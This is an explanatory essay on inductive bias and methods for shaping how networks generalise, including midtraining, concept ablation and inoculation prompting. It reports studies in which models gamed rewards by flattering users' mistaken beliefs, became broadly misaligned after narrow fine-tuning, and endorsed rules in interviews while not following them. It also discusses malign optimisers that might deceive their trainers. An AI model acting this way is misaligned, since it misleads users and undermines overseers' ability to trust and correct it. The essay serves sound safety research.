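People can consider only a few statements at once, and checking small groups of statements may not be enough to judge whether a whole text is plausible. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a text contains three claims: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the two coins match. The probability that any given two are true is 1/4, and so is the probability that all three are. If the last claim is instead that the coins differ, the probability for each pair is still 1/4, but the three claims can't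 all be true. A judge who checked only pairs could not tell these texts apart, and with more coins the same problem arises for larger groups. In a debate, a dishonest model could cite all the pairs as evidence that the contradictory text is plausible.

Comparing two versions of Z that differ in one sentence avoids multiplying a thousand probabilities, but the plausibility of that sentence may still depend on the rest of the library.

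Christiano later moved away from the idea of a Z much larger than the network. A network's weights are already a compressed summary of D, so he expected Z to be about as large as the weights and to look a lot like them. He thought it would be really hard to put such an object into a form people could reason with, and said this might just restate the original problem.

Barnes describes one possible form, a neural network with notes on what each part does. A note might say that a neuron responds to dogs' ears, and people could then use the network's activity to label new pictures. But a false note, such as one calling the snow detector a husky detector, would work just as well on D. Barnes hopes that people would give this note a low prior probability, because they would notice that the supposed husky detector gets no input from the parts that detect ears, tails or fur.

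This version is close to "microscope AI", a plan from the researcher Chris Olah that Hubinger evaluated in his 2020 overview. Olah would interpret a network after training it, whereas Barnes would search directly for one that people can understand. Both plans need a readable form of everything the network has learned, and such a form may not exist.

### Related experiments

No published experiment is known to have tested the full procedure. Several studies have tested parts of it or something similar.

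*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) models people's guesses in the Number Game. Players see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to the same hidden set. A language model proposed English descriptions of the set, such as "powers of two", and Ellis weighted each by a prior and by how well it explained the numbers. He fitted the prior to the average ratings of eight people, leaving out each rating he then tried to predict. With 50 to 100 proposed descriptions, the predictions came very close to the human ratings. They were significantly worse when the descriptions were written in Python instead of English.

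The experiment shows that researchers can extract a useful prior over short texts from human judgements. But Ellis measured success mainly by agreement with people on the same kind of question. He didn't test whether the prior leads to correct answers on a different distribution. The concepts were also much simpler than anything in Christiano's forecasting example.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that searching over readable hypotheses needn't take much computation. Each hypothesis combines an English description with a Python program, and the prior favours short descriptions. A language model revises a small set of hypotheses as each new example arrives. On 250 tasks in which people had to infer a rule for transforming lists, the method with five proposals at a time predicted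 which rules people would find difficult better than an earlier system did with 500,000.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026), is closer to the safety proposal. They increased a language model's reward by rewriting its instructions, without changing its weights. In one task, the model earned more reward for agreeing with the mistaken beliefs of trusting users and correcting those of sceptical users. The search produced instructions that described this strategy in plain English, and the researchers could delete the harmful parts. Across three tasks, deleting them generally made the model exploit the reward less and perform better on the real task. But in a few cases, odd remnants of the instructions still caused some of the bad behaviour.

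In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. This supports Christiano's worry that readable text may not perform as well as weights, although the researchers expect better search methods to narrow the gap. Their search also used no human prior, since the inspection came afterwards. A commenter said the method strongly resembled imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on that proposal.

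### When people's own judgements are wrong

A prior copied from people will include their mistakes. In the Number Game, people who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and they keep that answer even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for both orders, because the numbers are the same. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced this effect deliberately, to model human thinking, but a developer who wanted correct forecasts would have to remove it.

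In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski argues that learning the human prior would get us "99% of the way" but not all the way, because people don't fully endorse their own reactions. He compares the remaining problem to learning a language. Children hear plenty of mistakes and nobody can give them a complete set of grammatical rules, yet they learn a standard of correct usage that they can use to criticise their teachers. Demski wants a learner that can learn standards of inference in the same way.

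For this, the learner must treat all feedback as uncertain and open to reinterpretation. It might discover that a person gives worse ratings just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". It would then revise what it had learned from those ratings. The loss function therefore can't be fixed, because the learner must also learn what the feedback means. Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

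People should also be able to criticise how a learner reached an answer, even if the answer was right. In the husky example, they could object to using the background to identify a breed. With 1,000 photographs, this objection could be enough to reject the snow rule, even though the rule scores higher.

Ordinary Bayesian updating handles such feedback badly. Suppose two malign programs begin with the same code and have probabilities of 0.3 each, and an honest program has 0.4. If a person finds one of the malign programs and rules it out, rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the other malign program from 0.3 to 0.43. Demski would want it to fall, because a fault in one program is evidence against programs that resemble it. If it doesn't fall, people have to find every malign program themselves.

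A separate component could learn which kinds of hypothesis to distrust, but then people would need a way to correct that component too. Demski therefore wants a single system in which every part that can learn is open to criticism. His first attempt uses quantilizers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of a set of options thought to be mostly safe, instead of always taking the top one. The system would use this same cautious procedure to learn how to score the options, which options are safe, and how selective to be.

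Demski offers this as a proof of concept and lists several obstacles. People can't criticise reasoning they don't understand, so they would need much better tools for inspecting models. The system might have to run a malign hypothesis to evaluate it, which could itself be dangerous. It must also start out understanding feedback well enough to interpret corrections as people mean them. An objection to the snow rule, for example, could apply to snow alone, to all backgrounds, or to anything in the picture except the dog's face. The learner still needs an inductive bias to choose among these readings.

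## Methods that shape a network's inductive bias directly

Asking people which explanations they find plausible is a slow way to obtain a better inductive bias. Developers can also shape the bias directly through the network's architecture, the data it learns from first, or the way they fine-tune it. Researchers usually test such a method on the kind of new input they designed it for. Tests on kinds of input that nobody anticipated are rarer, and the results have mostly been worse.

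### Building an assumption into the architecture

A convolutional network, a standard design for images, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. A layer that turns a 28-by-28-pixel image into another of the same size has 614,656 weights if a separate weight connects each input pixel to each output pixel, but only nine if it is a convolution with a 3-by-3 filter.

Suppose the right half of every training image is black. In the unrestricted layer, the weights attached to that half never affect the loss, so the layer learns nothing about edges there. The convolution uses the same nine weights everywhere, so it detects edges on the right as well as on the left. Its design determines how it responds when a familiar shape moves to a new position, but not whether the network recognizes a husky standing on grass.

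The choice of optimiser and penalties on the weights make some solutions easier to reach without ruling any out, as the two penalties on w1 and w2 did in the three-bit example.

The assumption that position doesn't matter is among the easiest to build into a network, using convolution. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) mention convolution as a way to encode prior knowledge but note that such encoding can be difficult. They propose putting the knowledge into artificial training data instead.

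### Training on tasks drawn from a chosen prior

Their method needs only a prior from which a computer can draw examples. Training repeats three steps.

1. Draw a task t, such as a rule linking inputs to labels, from the prior p(t).
2. Draw a small data set D from that task, and one further input x with its label y.
3. Show the network D and x, and adjust its weights to lower −log₂ q(y|x, D).

After training the network on many such tasks, developers fix its weights. They then give it a real data set as D and use its prediction for a new x. Müller and colleagues call the trained network a prior-data fitted network.

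The network receives D and x together, so the earlier result about expected log loss applies to each pair (D, x). Wherever the sampling gives a pair positive probability, the loss is lowest when q(y|x, D) equals the probability that y really follows:

p(y|x, D) = Σ p(t|D) · p(y|x, t), summed over all tasks t.

The sum weights the forecast under each task by that task's posterior probability. The weight is p(t|D) because the choice of x carries no information about the task. The result is exactly the Bayesian prediction under the chosen prior.

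In the three-bit example, the prior is 0.8 on y = x1 and 0.2 on y = x2, and inputs are drawn from all eight possibilities. Sometimes every input in D has equal first two bits while x is 100. The label is 1 in 80 per cent of these cases, so a fully trained network predicts 1 with probability 0.8. A developer who wants 0.99 can get it by drawing y = x1 more often.

If the generator never produces an input such as 100, however, training does not constrain the forecast there. Müller and colleagues therefore prove their result only for data sets and inputs where the prior defines a posterior. Underspecification is still possible, but now for the data sets and inputs that the generator leaves out.

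Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves whose posteriors a computer can calculate exactly. The network's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones and became more accurate as the network trained on more sampled data sets. *Universal priors* (2026) reports similar agreement for priors made from two, five or ten randomly generated distributions. The difference between the network and the exact method was small compared with the exact method's own error.

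TabPFN, a well-known network of this kind, makes predictions from tables of data. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), its developers trained it on about 130 million artificial data sets drawn from structural causal models, which specify how some variables influence others. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) points out that nobody can inspect or edit the resulting prior for a particular feature. For example, a doctor who knows that one column is unreliable cannot adjust the prior to account for it.

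A later version, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, was trained on tasks whose causal mechanisms change over time, to make it more robust to such drift. Its designers could sample only the kinds of drift they anticipated, so a change such as a hospital replacing its scanner may not resemble any sampled task.

### Training towards Solomonoff induction

If every ordinary prior leaves something out, developers could sample from a universal prior instead. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the outputs of random programs. They prove that this procedure converges to Solomonoff induction given unlimited data, unlimited program length and running time, and a network that can represent and find the best solution.

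In practice, each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and produced at most 256 output symbols. The resulting networks did somewhat better than networks without this training on fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Like every computable predictor, they are not universal, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction.

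For a more exact test, they used sequences in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. These sequences have an optimal predictor, and it was matched by both the largest Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time). When the researchers extended the sequences from 256 symbols to 1,024, the LSTMs still predicted well but the Transformers failed. Both types had learned from the same prior and reached nearly the same loss, so the difference on longer sequences must have come from their architectures.

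Grau-Moya and colleagues also prove that developers can greatly change the programs' probabilities without losing universality. They used this freedom to produce 137 times as many "interesting" programs, but they concede that random programs may not resemble the tasks people care about. Human-written text resembles those tasks more closely.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what happens when a network falls slightly short of the ideal predictor. Let η be the network's expected extra log loss over a whole sequence, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior. On a single task with prior weight w, the network's loss above that of somebody who knew the task is at most

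1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w) bits.

The second term can be very large for a rare task, and Li and Teng prove that no better general bound exists, apart from the constant. They do this by altering an ideal predictor's forecasts after one rare opening. Suppose the opening has a probability of one in a million, and the altered predictor replaces its next 10,000 forecasts with coin tosses. Its expected loss rises by at most 0.01 bits, but all 10,000 forecasts are useless on a task that always begins with this opening and continues predictably.

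Developers can guard against high loss on a rare family of tasks by sampling it more often during training. Suppose the family has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and η is 0.01. The network's average loss is then at most about 32 bits higher than that of a Bayesian who knew the task came from this family. If developers devote a tenth of the training to the family and reach the same η, the limit falls to about 5 bits. They can do this only for a family they have thought of, and the theorem gives no limit for tasks with a prior weight of zero.

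### Giving a network a better starting point

A prior-fitted network's weights stay fixed on a new task. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, let the weights change but choose initial weights that encode a prior over formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings made of one or more copies of AB, and the prior favours languages with short definitions.

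In each round, the researchers drew a language from the prior and trained a copy of the network on a few of its strings. They measured the copy's errors on other strings from that language, then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. This technique, called meta-learning, is meant to produce starting weights from which a network quickly learns any language that is likely under the prior.

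They tested the network on 56 languages kept out of this training. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to do equally well, but the prepared network came close to the Bayesian learner. The prepared network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days. The method worked less well with Transformers than with LSTMs.

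McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among, so lower is better. Preparation reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67 with all the data, but from 57.4 to 51.2 with a thirty-second of the data and a small network, because inductive bias matters more when there is less evidence.

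English is very different from these formal languages, so the experiment also shows how far the bias carries over. The prior contained a device for unlimited repetition, and the prepared network was generally better at sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". On one set of grammar tests without these sentences, it scored 73.3 per cent and the ordinary network scored 73.2. On a similar set with implausible sentences, the scores were 72.1 and 71.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from the repetition device in the prior.

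*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network has not acquired a prior. A Bayesian prior continues to count against implausible hypotheses throughout learning. The loss here has no term that does this, so nothing prevents gradient descent from moving away from the good starting point. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the training loss fell but the loss on new strings rose.

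They also criticise the original measure of success, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one language, every string is a number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 A's each, the network scored perfectly on the original measure. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 A's and failed at every greater length, whereas the Bayesian learner had found a rule that holds for any length. With 100,000 training strings, the network was still correct only up to 45 A's.

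The criticism is right about the word "prior", and early stopping has to be counted as part of the method. The method still has an advantage over an ordinary network, and counting to 38 after training on counts of at most 16 is real extrapolation. But the network did not learn the general counting rule, and the standard test would not have revealed this to a developer who wanted that rule.

### Changing what a language model reads first

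Language models learn from such varied text that nobody can specify their prior by sampling tasks, but developers can still alter the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI in the training data affect how a model expects an AI assistant to behave. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text.

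The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text, about 1 per cent of which was artificial articles, stories and lectures about AI systems facing a difficult choice. These systems behaved badly in one model's training text and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of situations.

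| Training text | Harmful choices, situations like those in the artificial documents | Harmful choices, situations with no such documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| With badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to situations for which the researchers had written no documents. It also persisted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning to make them helpful and safe. When the fine-tuned models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

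The situations without documents were still multiple-choice questions about the same broad risks, including deception and seeking power, so the shift is fairly small. After fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model, which would have been hard to foresee. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. If so, developers can't judge a document's effect on the final model just by reading it.

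Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of this training. The method therefore takes little enough compute to apply to an existing model, in a stage called midtraining. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, a model first trains on artificial documents about a "constitution", a list of rules for its behaviour. It then trains on answers that another model wrote with access to the constitution. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge model rates as consistent with the rules.

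### A stress test of midtraining

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) designed fine-tuning data that deliberately leaves the model's aim undetermined. The model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It could follow a charter that shares out work fairly, or it could choose the cheapest crew. Both policies select the same crew in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples.

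In midtraining, before fine-tuning, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. The fine-tuning data fit both policies equally well. On test voyages where the policies differ, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time, so midtraining had steered each copy toward the policy the researchers wanted.

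They then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent in the copy trained on text about the charter, and profit-seeking fell from 92 to 46 per cent in the other copy. When the researchers asked the first copy about its rules, its answers endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who relied on interviews would have missed the change in its behaviour.

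The altered examples help explain this failure because they break the tie between the two policies. The profit policy now fits all 8,192 cases, while the charter fits only 8,028. Enough such examples outweigh even a strong prior preference, as the husky photographs did. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels had a similarly large effect, but it corrected the agents' behaviour. The experiment mainly shows that midtraining gives little protection against the mistakes that real fine-tuning data are bound to contain.

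Another of their experiments is a better test of generalisation, because the data don't contradict the intended rule. The midtraining documents included all seven of the charter's clauses, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. On voyages that depended on the other two, midtraining raised correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing a dispatcher applying them. Developers use midtraining partly because they can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, so this weakness affects one of its main purposes.

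The result also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. In another model, midtraining increased charter-following by 34 per cent when fine-tuning used worked examples, but by only 8 per cent when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the researchers allowed written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions with a single random seed, and they expect AI companies to have better recipes than the public ones. They also reviewed other work and found mixed results. Researchers at Anthropic found that documents about a constitution improved behaviour in new agent tasks, an improvement that survived reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that artificial documents did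 not prevent the broad misalignment that can follow when a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward.

### Removing or penalising a concept during fine-tuning

Midtraining tries to make the intended solution more attractive. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and her co-authors introduced in 2025, makes an unwanted solution unavailable while the model learns. Developers find a direction v in the network's internal activity that corresponds to an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they replace each activity vector h with

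h − (h · v)v,

where v has length 1. This removes the part of h that lies along v. After fine-tuning, they stop editing the activity and use the model normally.

The three-bit example shows why the effect can last. Let the forecast be w1·x1 + w2·x2, with both weights starting at zero. Because x1 and x2 are the same in every training example, ordinary gradient descent raises both weights equally until each reaches 0.5. If developers set x2 to zero during training, w2 doesn't affect the loss and stays at zero, while w1 rises to 1. When they restore x2, the forecast equals x1 on every input, including the four unseen ones. This method uses the same data as ordinary training, but it requires developers to know that x2 is the feature to remove.

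Nadaf's experiment with persona directions used this kind of ablation, and it eliminated misaligned answers. The directions overlap with those associated with the model's normal behaviour as an assistant, so removing them might have damaged the model more generally. Nadaf removed the overlap from the directions, repeated the experiment, and again found no misaligned answers. He also cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same operation reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes.

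A direction worth removing for one data set may be the wrong one for another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a model that became misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced the misalignment, but removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made it worse. So developers can't rely on a standard list of directions, and for a new data set they may not know which direction to look for.

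Developers can also penalise the unwanted concept without removing it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour and penalises the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six subjects, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent without making the model worse at its task. Unlike Nadaf's ablation, the penalty still let the model learn the intended narrow behaviour.

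The misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, and there were signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers to produce it. The penalty covers only a fixed list of features, so if the broad solution remains easier to learn than the narrow one, further training can still reach it through features or layers the penalty doesn't cover.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting requires no knowledge of a network's internals. Developers who have to fine-tune on flawed data add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the flaw, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and omit it when people use the model.

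The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising. Suppose a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 1/1,024. The loss is 10 bits, and training can lower it by changing how the model behaves in general. If the instruction raises the probability to 1/2 before training, the loss is 1 bit and the model has much less to learn. In line with this, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding that instructions work better when they elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly. It adds that many instructions fail to elicit it, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests.

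*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code in this way showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary conditions. But the behaviour came back easily when the researchers told the model "You are evil", and to some degree when they told it "You write insecure code" or even "You write secure code".

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) measures the same problem with data that can lead a model to identify as Adolf Hitler. The researchers' inoculation prompt asked for answers that a well-known person from the twentieth century might have given. Without a prompt, no inoculated model claimed to be Hitler, and 2 per cent of their answers were misaligned, compared with 11 per cent for models trained without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt restored, the inoculated models identified as Hitler 90 per cent of the time. Some other prompts raised their rate of misaligned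 answers to 13 per cent, slightly above the rate without inoculation.

The size of the problem varies between settings. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of these experiments with another model and a data set of obvious lies, and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721. The original experiment also found a low rate for that model and data, though the replication used one random seed and eight questions.

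Inoculation raises a new question that the training data don't settle, which is what prompts will trigger the bad behavior. Every bad example comes with the instruction, so the data fit both a model that misbehaves only after those exact words and one that misbehaves after anything similar. The network's existing bias determines what counts as similar. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the ordinary instruction with an invented token whose meaning the model had learned earlier. All three new prompts containing the token increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the instruction often did too, which suggests that the model was responding more to the token than to the sentence's meaning.

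*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts were more likely to bring the behaviour back if they produced internal activity similar to that of the training prompts. This predicted the result better than similarity of words or meaning did, which suggests that wording is a poor guide to which prompts developers should test before release. The study covers two behaviours in one family of models and doesn't establish that the similarity causes the behaviour to return. A test based on internal activity could still find dangerous prompts that a person reading them would consider harmless.

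## Whether shaping the bias can replace a theory of induction

Midtraining, ablation and inoculation all change how a network generalizes to new inputs, and developers can use them without a general theory of correct inference. This might suggest that nobody needs such a theory.

A strong version of this conclusion is that developers who shape a learner's bias well and test the result thoroughly could rely on the model in use, and would not need an idealised theory of induction. A weak version is that shaping makes harmful generalisation less likely now, before anyone has an adequate theory, whether or not people need one later.

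The strong claim requires that the only bias that matters is that of the learner actually in use. It also requires that developers can set that bias reliably, even for situations they haven't thought of, and can tell from their tests whether they have succeeded. The weak claim requires only that shaping the bias does more good than harm.

### The learner people actually use

Nobody will ever deploy Solomonoff induction, so its faults can't directly hurt anyone. In the comments on Demski's prospectus, Hubinger noted that a network's prior might be malign even if the universal prior were not. He saw the main point of the inner alignment problem as being that whatever prior people use in practice will probably be malign. A training process that removed the reasons for expecting this would be significant progress, even if the universal prior remained malign.

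Demski replied that if the universal prior were harmless and networks were not, he would argue strongly for replacing networks with more direct approximations of the universal prior. He granted that this would mean giving up a lot. A theory could therefore matter by changing which learner people build. This is still a remote prospect because the approximations that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained were themselves neural networks, with the biases of their architectures.

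Richard Ngo doubted that formal tools should come first. He argued that formal methods would be of little use for writing a new country's constitution or predicting what a particular person will do. He thought that the less researchers know about mesa-optimisers, the more they should aim for qualitative understanding, because quantitative work has to build on it. Demski agreed with much of this but still expected to find formal problems worth working on.

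Ngo's argument supports the weak claim, because it gives researchers a reason to work on trained networks without waiting for a theory. It gives less support to the strong claim, because people can amend a constitution after it has worked badly but may not get the chance to correct an AI system that fails once at a critical moment.

### Norton's case against universal rules

The philosopher John Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that there are no universal rules of inductive inference for an ideal theory to state. The conclusion of an inductive inference goes beyond its premises, so the inference works only in a world with the right features. A run of snowy winters supports the inference that the next one will be snowy if the climate is stable, but not if it is warming, so a fact about the climate warrants the inference. Norton adds that no single fact warrants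 every inductive inference, and concludes that "All induction is local." John Stuart Mill proposed the uniformity of nature as such a fact, but most things in nature vary, and nobody has managed to specify in general which ones don't.

He illustrates this with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. The next number is 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are 1 followed by the odd primes, and 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2,645. Asking for the simplest rule doesn't help until somebody specifies what counts as simple.

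Galileo met the same numbers as the relative distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, and he had a fact that settles how they continue. The ratios are the same whatever unit of time one uses. If the unit doubles, the distances combine in pairs, 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, which gives 4, 12 and 20, again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. Norton reports that any law with this property makes the distance in interval t proportional to

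tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ, for some positive number p.

The first two distances are 1 and 3, so 2ᵖ − 1 = 3 and p = 2. The formula then becomes 2t − 1, which gives the odd numbers. One measured ratio and one fact about falling bodies are therefore enough to choose this sequence without a general theory of simplicity.

A convolutional network uses a similar fact, that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. If Norton is right, there is no true theory of induction, so developers who build such facts into their learners are not using a substitute for one.

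Norton argues against universal rules of induction by examining a sample of proposed rules, finding that each fails, and inferring that the rest probably fail too. This is not a proof, because someone might still find a better rule.

Norton's theory also creates a difficulty for the strong claim. A fact warrants inferences only in its own domain, so a model's good generalisation in one domain does not warrant trusting it in another, and people ask language models about almost everything. Norton argues that joining all the local facts into one enormous fact would not help, because anyone who used it would still have to find the part that applies to the case at hand. A general-purpose model has to do this for every new prompt, and its inductive bias affects which part it finds.

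### Coarse shaping and the missing guarantee

Demski objected to shaping in a conversation about a research proposal. The researchers worried that a model would first acquire a rough version of the intended goal, then learn enough about the world to raise its score by deceiving its trainers instead of correcting the goal. They hoped to shape the early goal in very coarse ways, for example by giving the model a strong preference for cooperation or a low tolerance for risk. Demski answered that nobody has formally connected the training objective to the goals a model learns, so nobody can guarantee that even a coarse adjustment will carry over.

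A commenter objected that some connection must exist, because learned goals come from the objective, the data and the learner's bias. Demski replied that he meant only that, in training of any practical interest, he saw no strong reason to make any specific prediction about a model's goals from the details of its training.

Later experiments have weakened that statement. In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, midtraining largely determined which aim a model adopted when the fine-tuning data left the aim open, which is the kind of connection Demski found missing. But a few contrary examples undid much of the effect. Researchers can now make some predictions of this sort, but they do not know in advance where those predictions will fail.

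Demski also complained that people mistake particular stories about how misaligned optimisers arise for the problem itself, and then try to block each story. One person he spoke to relied on the analogy with evolution, and so thought the danger applied to networks trained to pursue rewards but not to networks like GPT that only predict. For Demski, such stories merely illustrate a more general argument:

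1. A rich space of hypotheses contains some malign optimisers, even if they are rare.
2. A powerful search returns only hypotheses with very good scores.
3. Some malign optimisers have very good scores.
4. There is therefore some chance that the search returns one.

Ruling out one account of how such optimisers could arise doesn't refute any of the argument's four steps. However, we can't tell from the argument how likely they are to arise, and few people would worry about a chance of one in a billion. Ngo objected that demanding proof that such optimisers won't arise, without a plausible case that they will, means singling out one possibility among many. Demski conceded that there has to be some positive reason for worry, but thought the general argument provided it.

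Shaping can't remove malign hypotheses from the space, but it may make a search less likely to return one. Demski's objection therefore counts against the strong claim, which needs some assurance about situations nobody foresaw, but not against the weak claim.

The weak claim can also fail if shaping persuades developers to release a model they would otherwise have held back. In the charter experiment, the model kept endorsing the charter in interviews after it had mostly stopped following it. If shaping halves the chance of a disaster in each use but leads people to use the model for three times as many dangerous tasks, the expected number of disasters rises by half.

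### When a learner can find a better prior

Christiano argues that a system is unstable if its prior is worse than one it could learn. Further training then tends to move it towards the better prior, and developers who want to prevent this have to work against it constantly. He doesn't expect any network to have the ideal prior, but he asks for a prior good enough that the network can't learn another that predictably outperforms it.

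How far this threatens shaping depends on whether the shaped bias raises the training loss. In the three-bit example, a preference for y = x1 over y = x2 does not raise the loss on the training inputs, so more data of the same kind would not push the model away from it. Further training can weaken a preference that does raise the loss. In the charter experiment, following the charter raised the loss on the contrary examples. But misalignment also returned under BLOCK-EM's penalty when the researchers prolonged fine-tuning, even though the penalty had not made the model worse at its task, so finding no measured harm to performance is only weak evidence that a shaped bias will last.

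None of this favours an idealised theory of induction over shaping the bias. Christiano gives Solomonoff's universal prior as an example of a prior that does worse than some alternatives because of the agents it contains. His proposed remedy, learning the prior from human judgements, is also a way of shaping a learner's bias.

### The bias of the shaping procedure

A procedure that instils a bias must have a bias of its own, as must any learner that works from data alone. The procedure's data are the tasks that developers train on, and its output is a learner. Suppose a developer wants networks to recognise animals by shape and not by background. They prepare a hundred tasks in which the two clues agree at first, and reward the network for following shape when the clues later conflict. In all hundred tasks, the animals have sharper edges than the background. A preference for shape and a preference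 for sharp edges would fit the tasks equally well, so the network might acquire either. Its answer when shown a blurred dog behind a sharp fence would depend on which one it had acquired.

The developer can separate these two preferences by adding tasks with blurred animals. But other preferences will still fit all the tasks, and which of them the model learns must depend on some further bias.

This regress shows that developers can't produce a bias from data alone. Shaping the bias may still achieve a lot, because varied tasks may leave only ambiguities that rarely matter. The regress also doesn't support an idealised theory, because someone has to choose the programming language for Solomonoff induction, and a rule for choosing it would need its own justification.

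Critics have pressed a similar regress against Norton. If a fact warrants an inference, people need evidence for that fact, which takes another inference warranted by a more general fact, apparently without end. Norton replies in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that in a mature science, more and less general facts can support each other, so support needn't come from ever more general facts. Scientists adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it, and later have to find independent evidence for it. Elsewhere Norton adds that even if his theory fails to stop the regress, it is no worse off than any other account of induction.

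Developers can likewise assume that the hundred tasks instilled a preference for shape, and then test that assumption on blurred images of dogs. But Norton requires scientists to later justify their provisional assumptions, and a developer can do that only with evidence about the inputs in question.

### How far a test reaches

A test of generalisation covers only some of the inputs a model could receive, so trusting the model on the rest means inferring its untested behaviour from its tested behaviour. Developers could support that inference by showing that similar tests were reliable for earlier models, but they would then have to assume that the new model resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter.

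The regress stops quickly in one case, when testers can sample inputs at random from the deployment distribution. If they draw 10,000 inputs and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Norton gives random sampling as an example of a local fact that warrants a probabilistic inference. But testers can't sample next year's prompts today, and a failure rate just under this limit would still mean nearly 300 failures in every million uses.

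The limit also treats all failures alike. Demski suggests studying importance-weighted accuracy, which counts each error by the damage it does. Suppose that in a million uses one model makes 100 errors costing 1 dollar each, and another makes a single error costing a million dollars. The second model's error rate is a hundred times lower, but it does ten thousand times as much damage in total. Weighting would reveal the difference if the costly case were in the test. Demski notes that any average is taken over some distribution, and that the result in the real world could be catastrophic even if the average is good.

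Testers can improve on random sampling by searching for inputs on which plausible hypotheses disagree, as one commenter on the prospectus recommended. In the three-bit example, this search would directly select an input like 100. But it finds disagreements only among the hypotheses included in the search, and the CoinRun agents show that trained models can all learn the same wrong goal.

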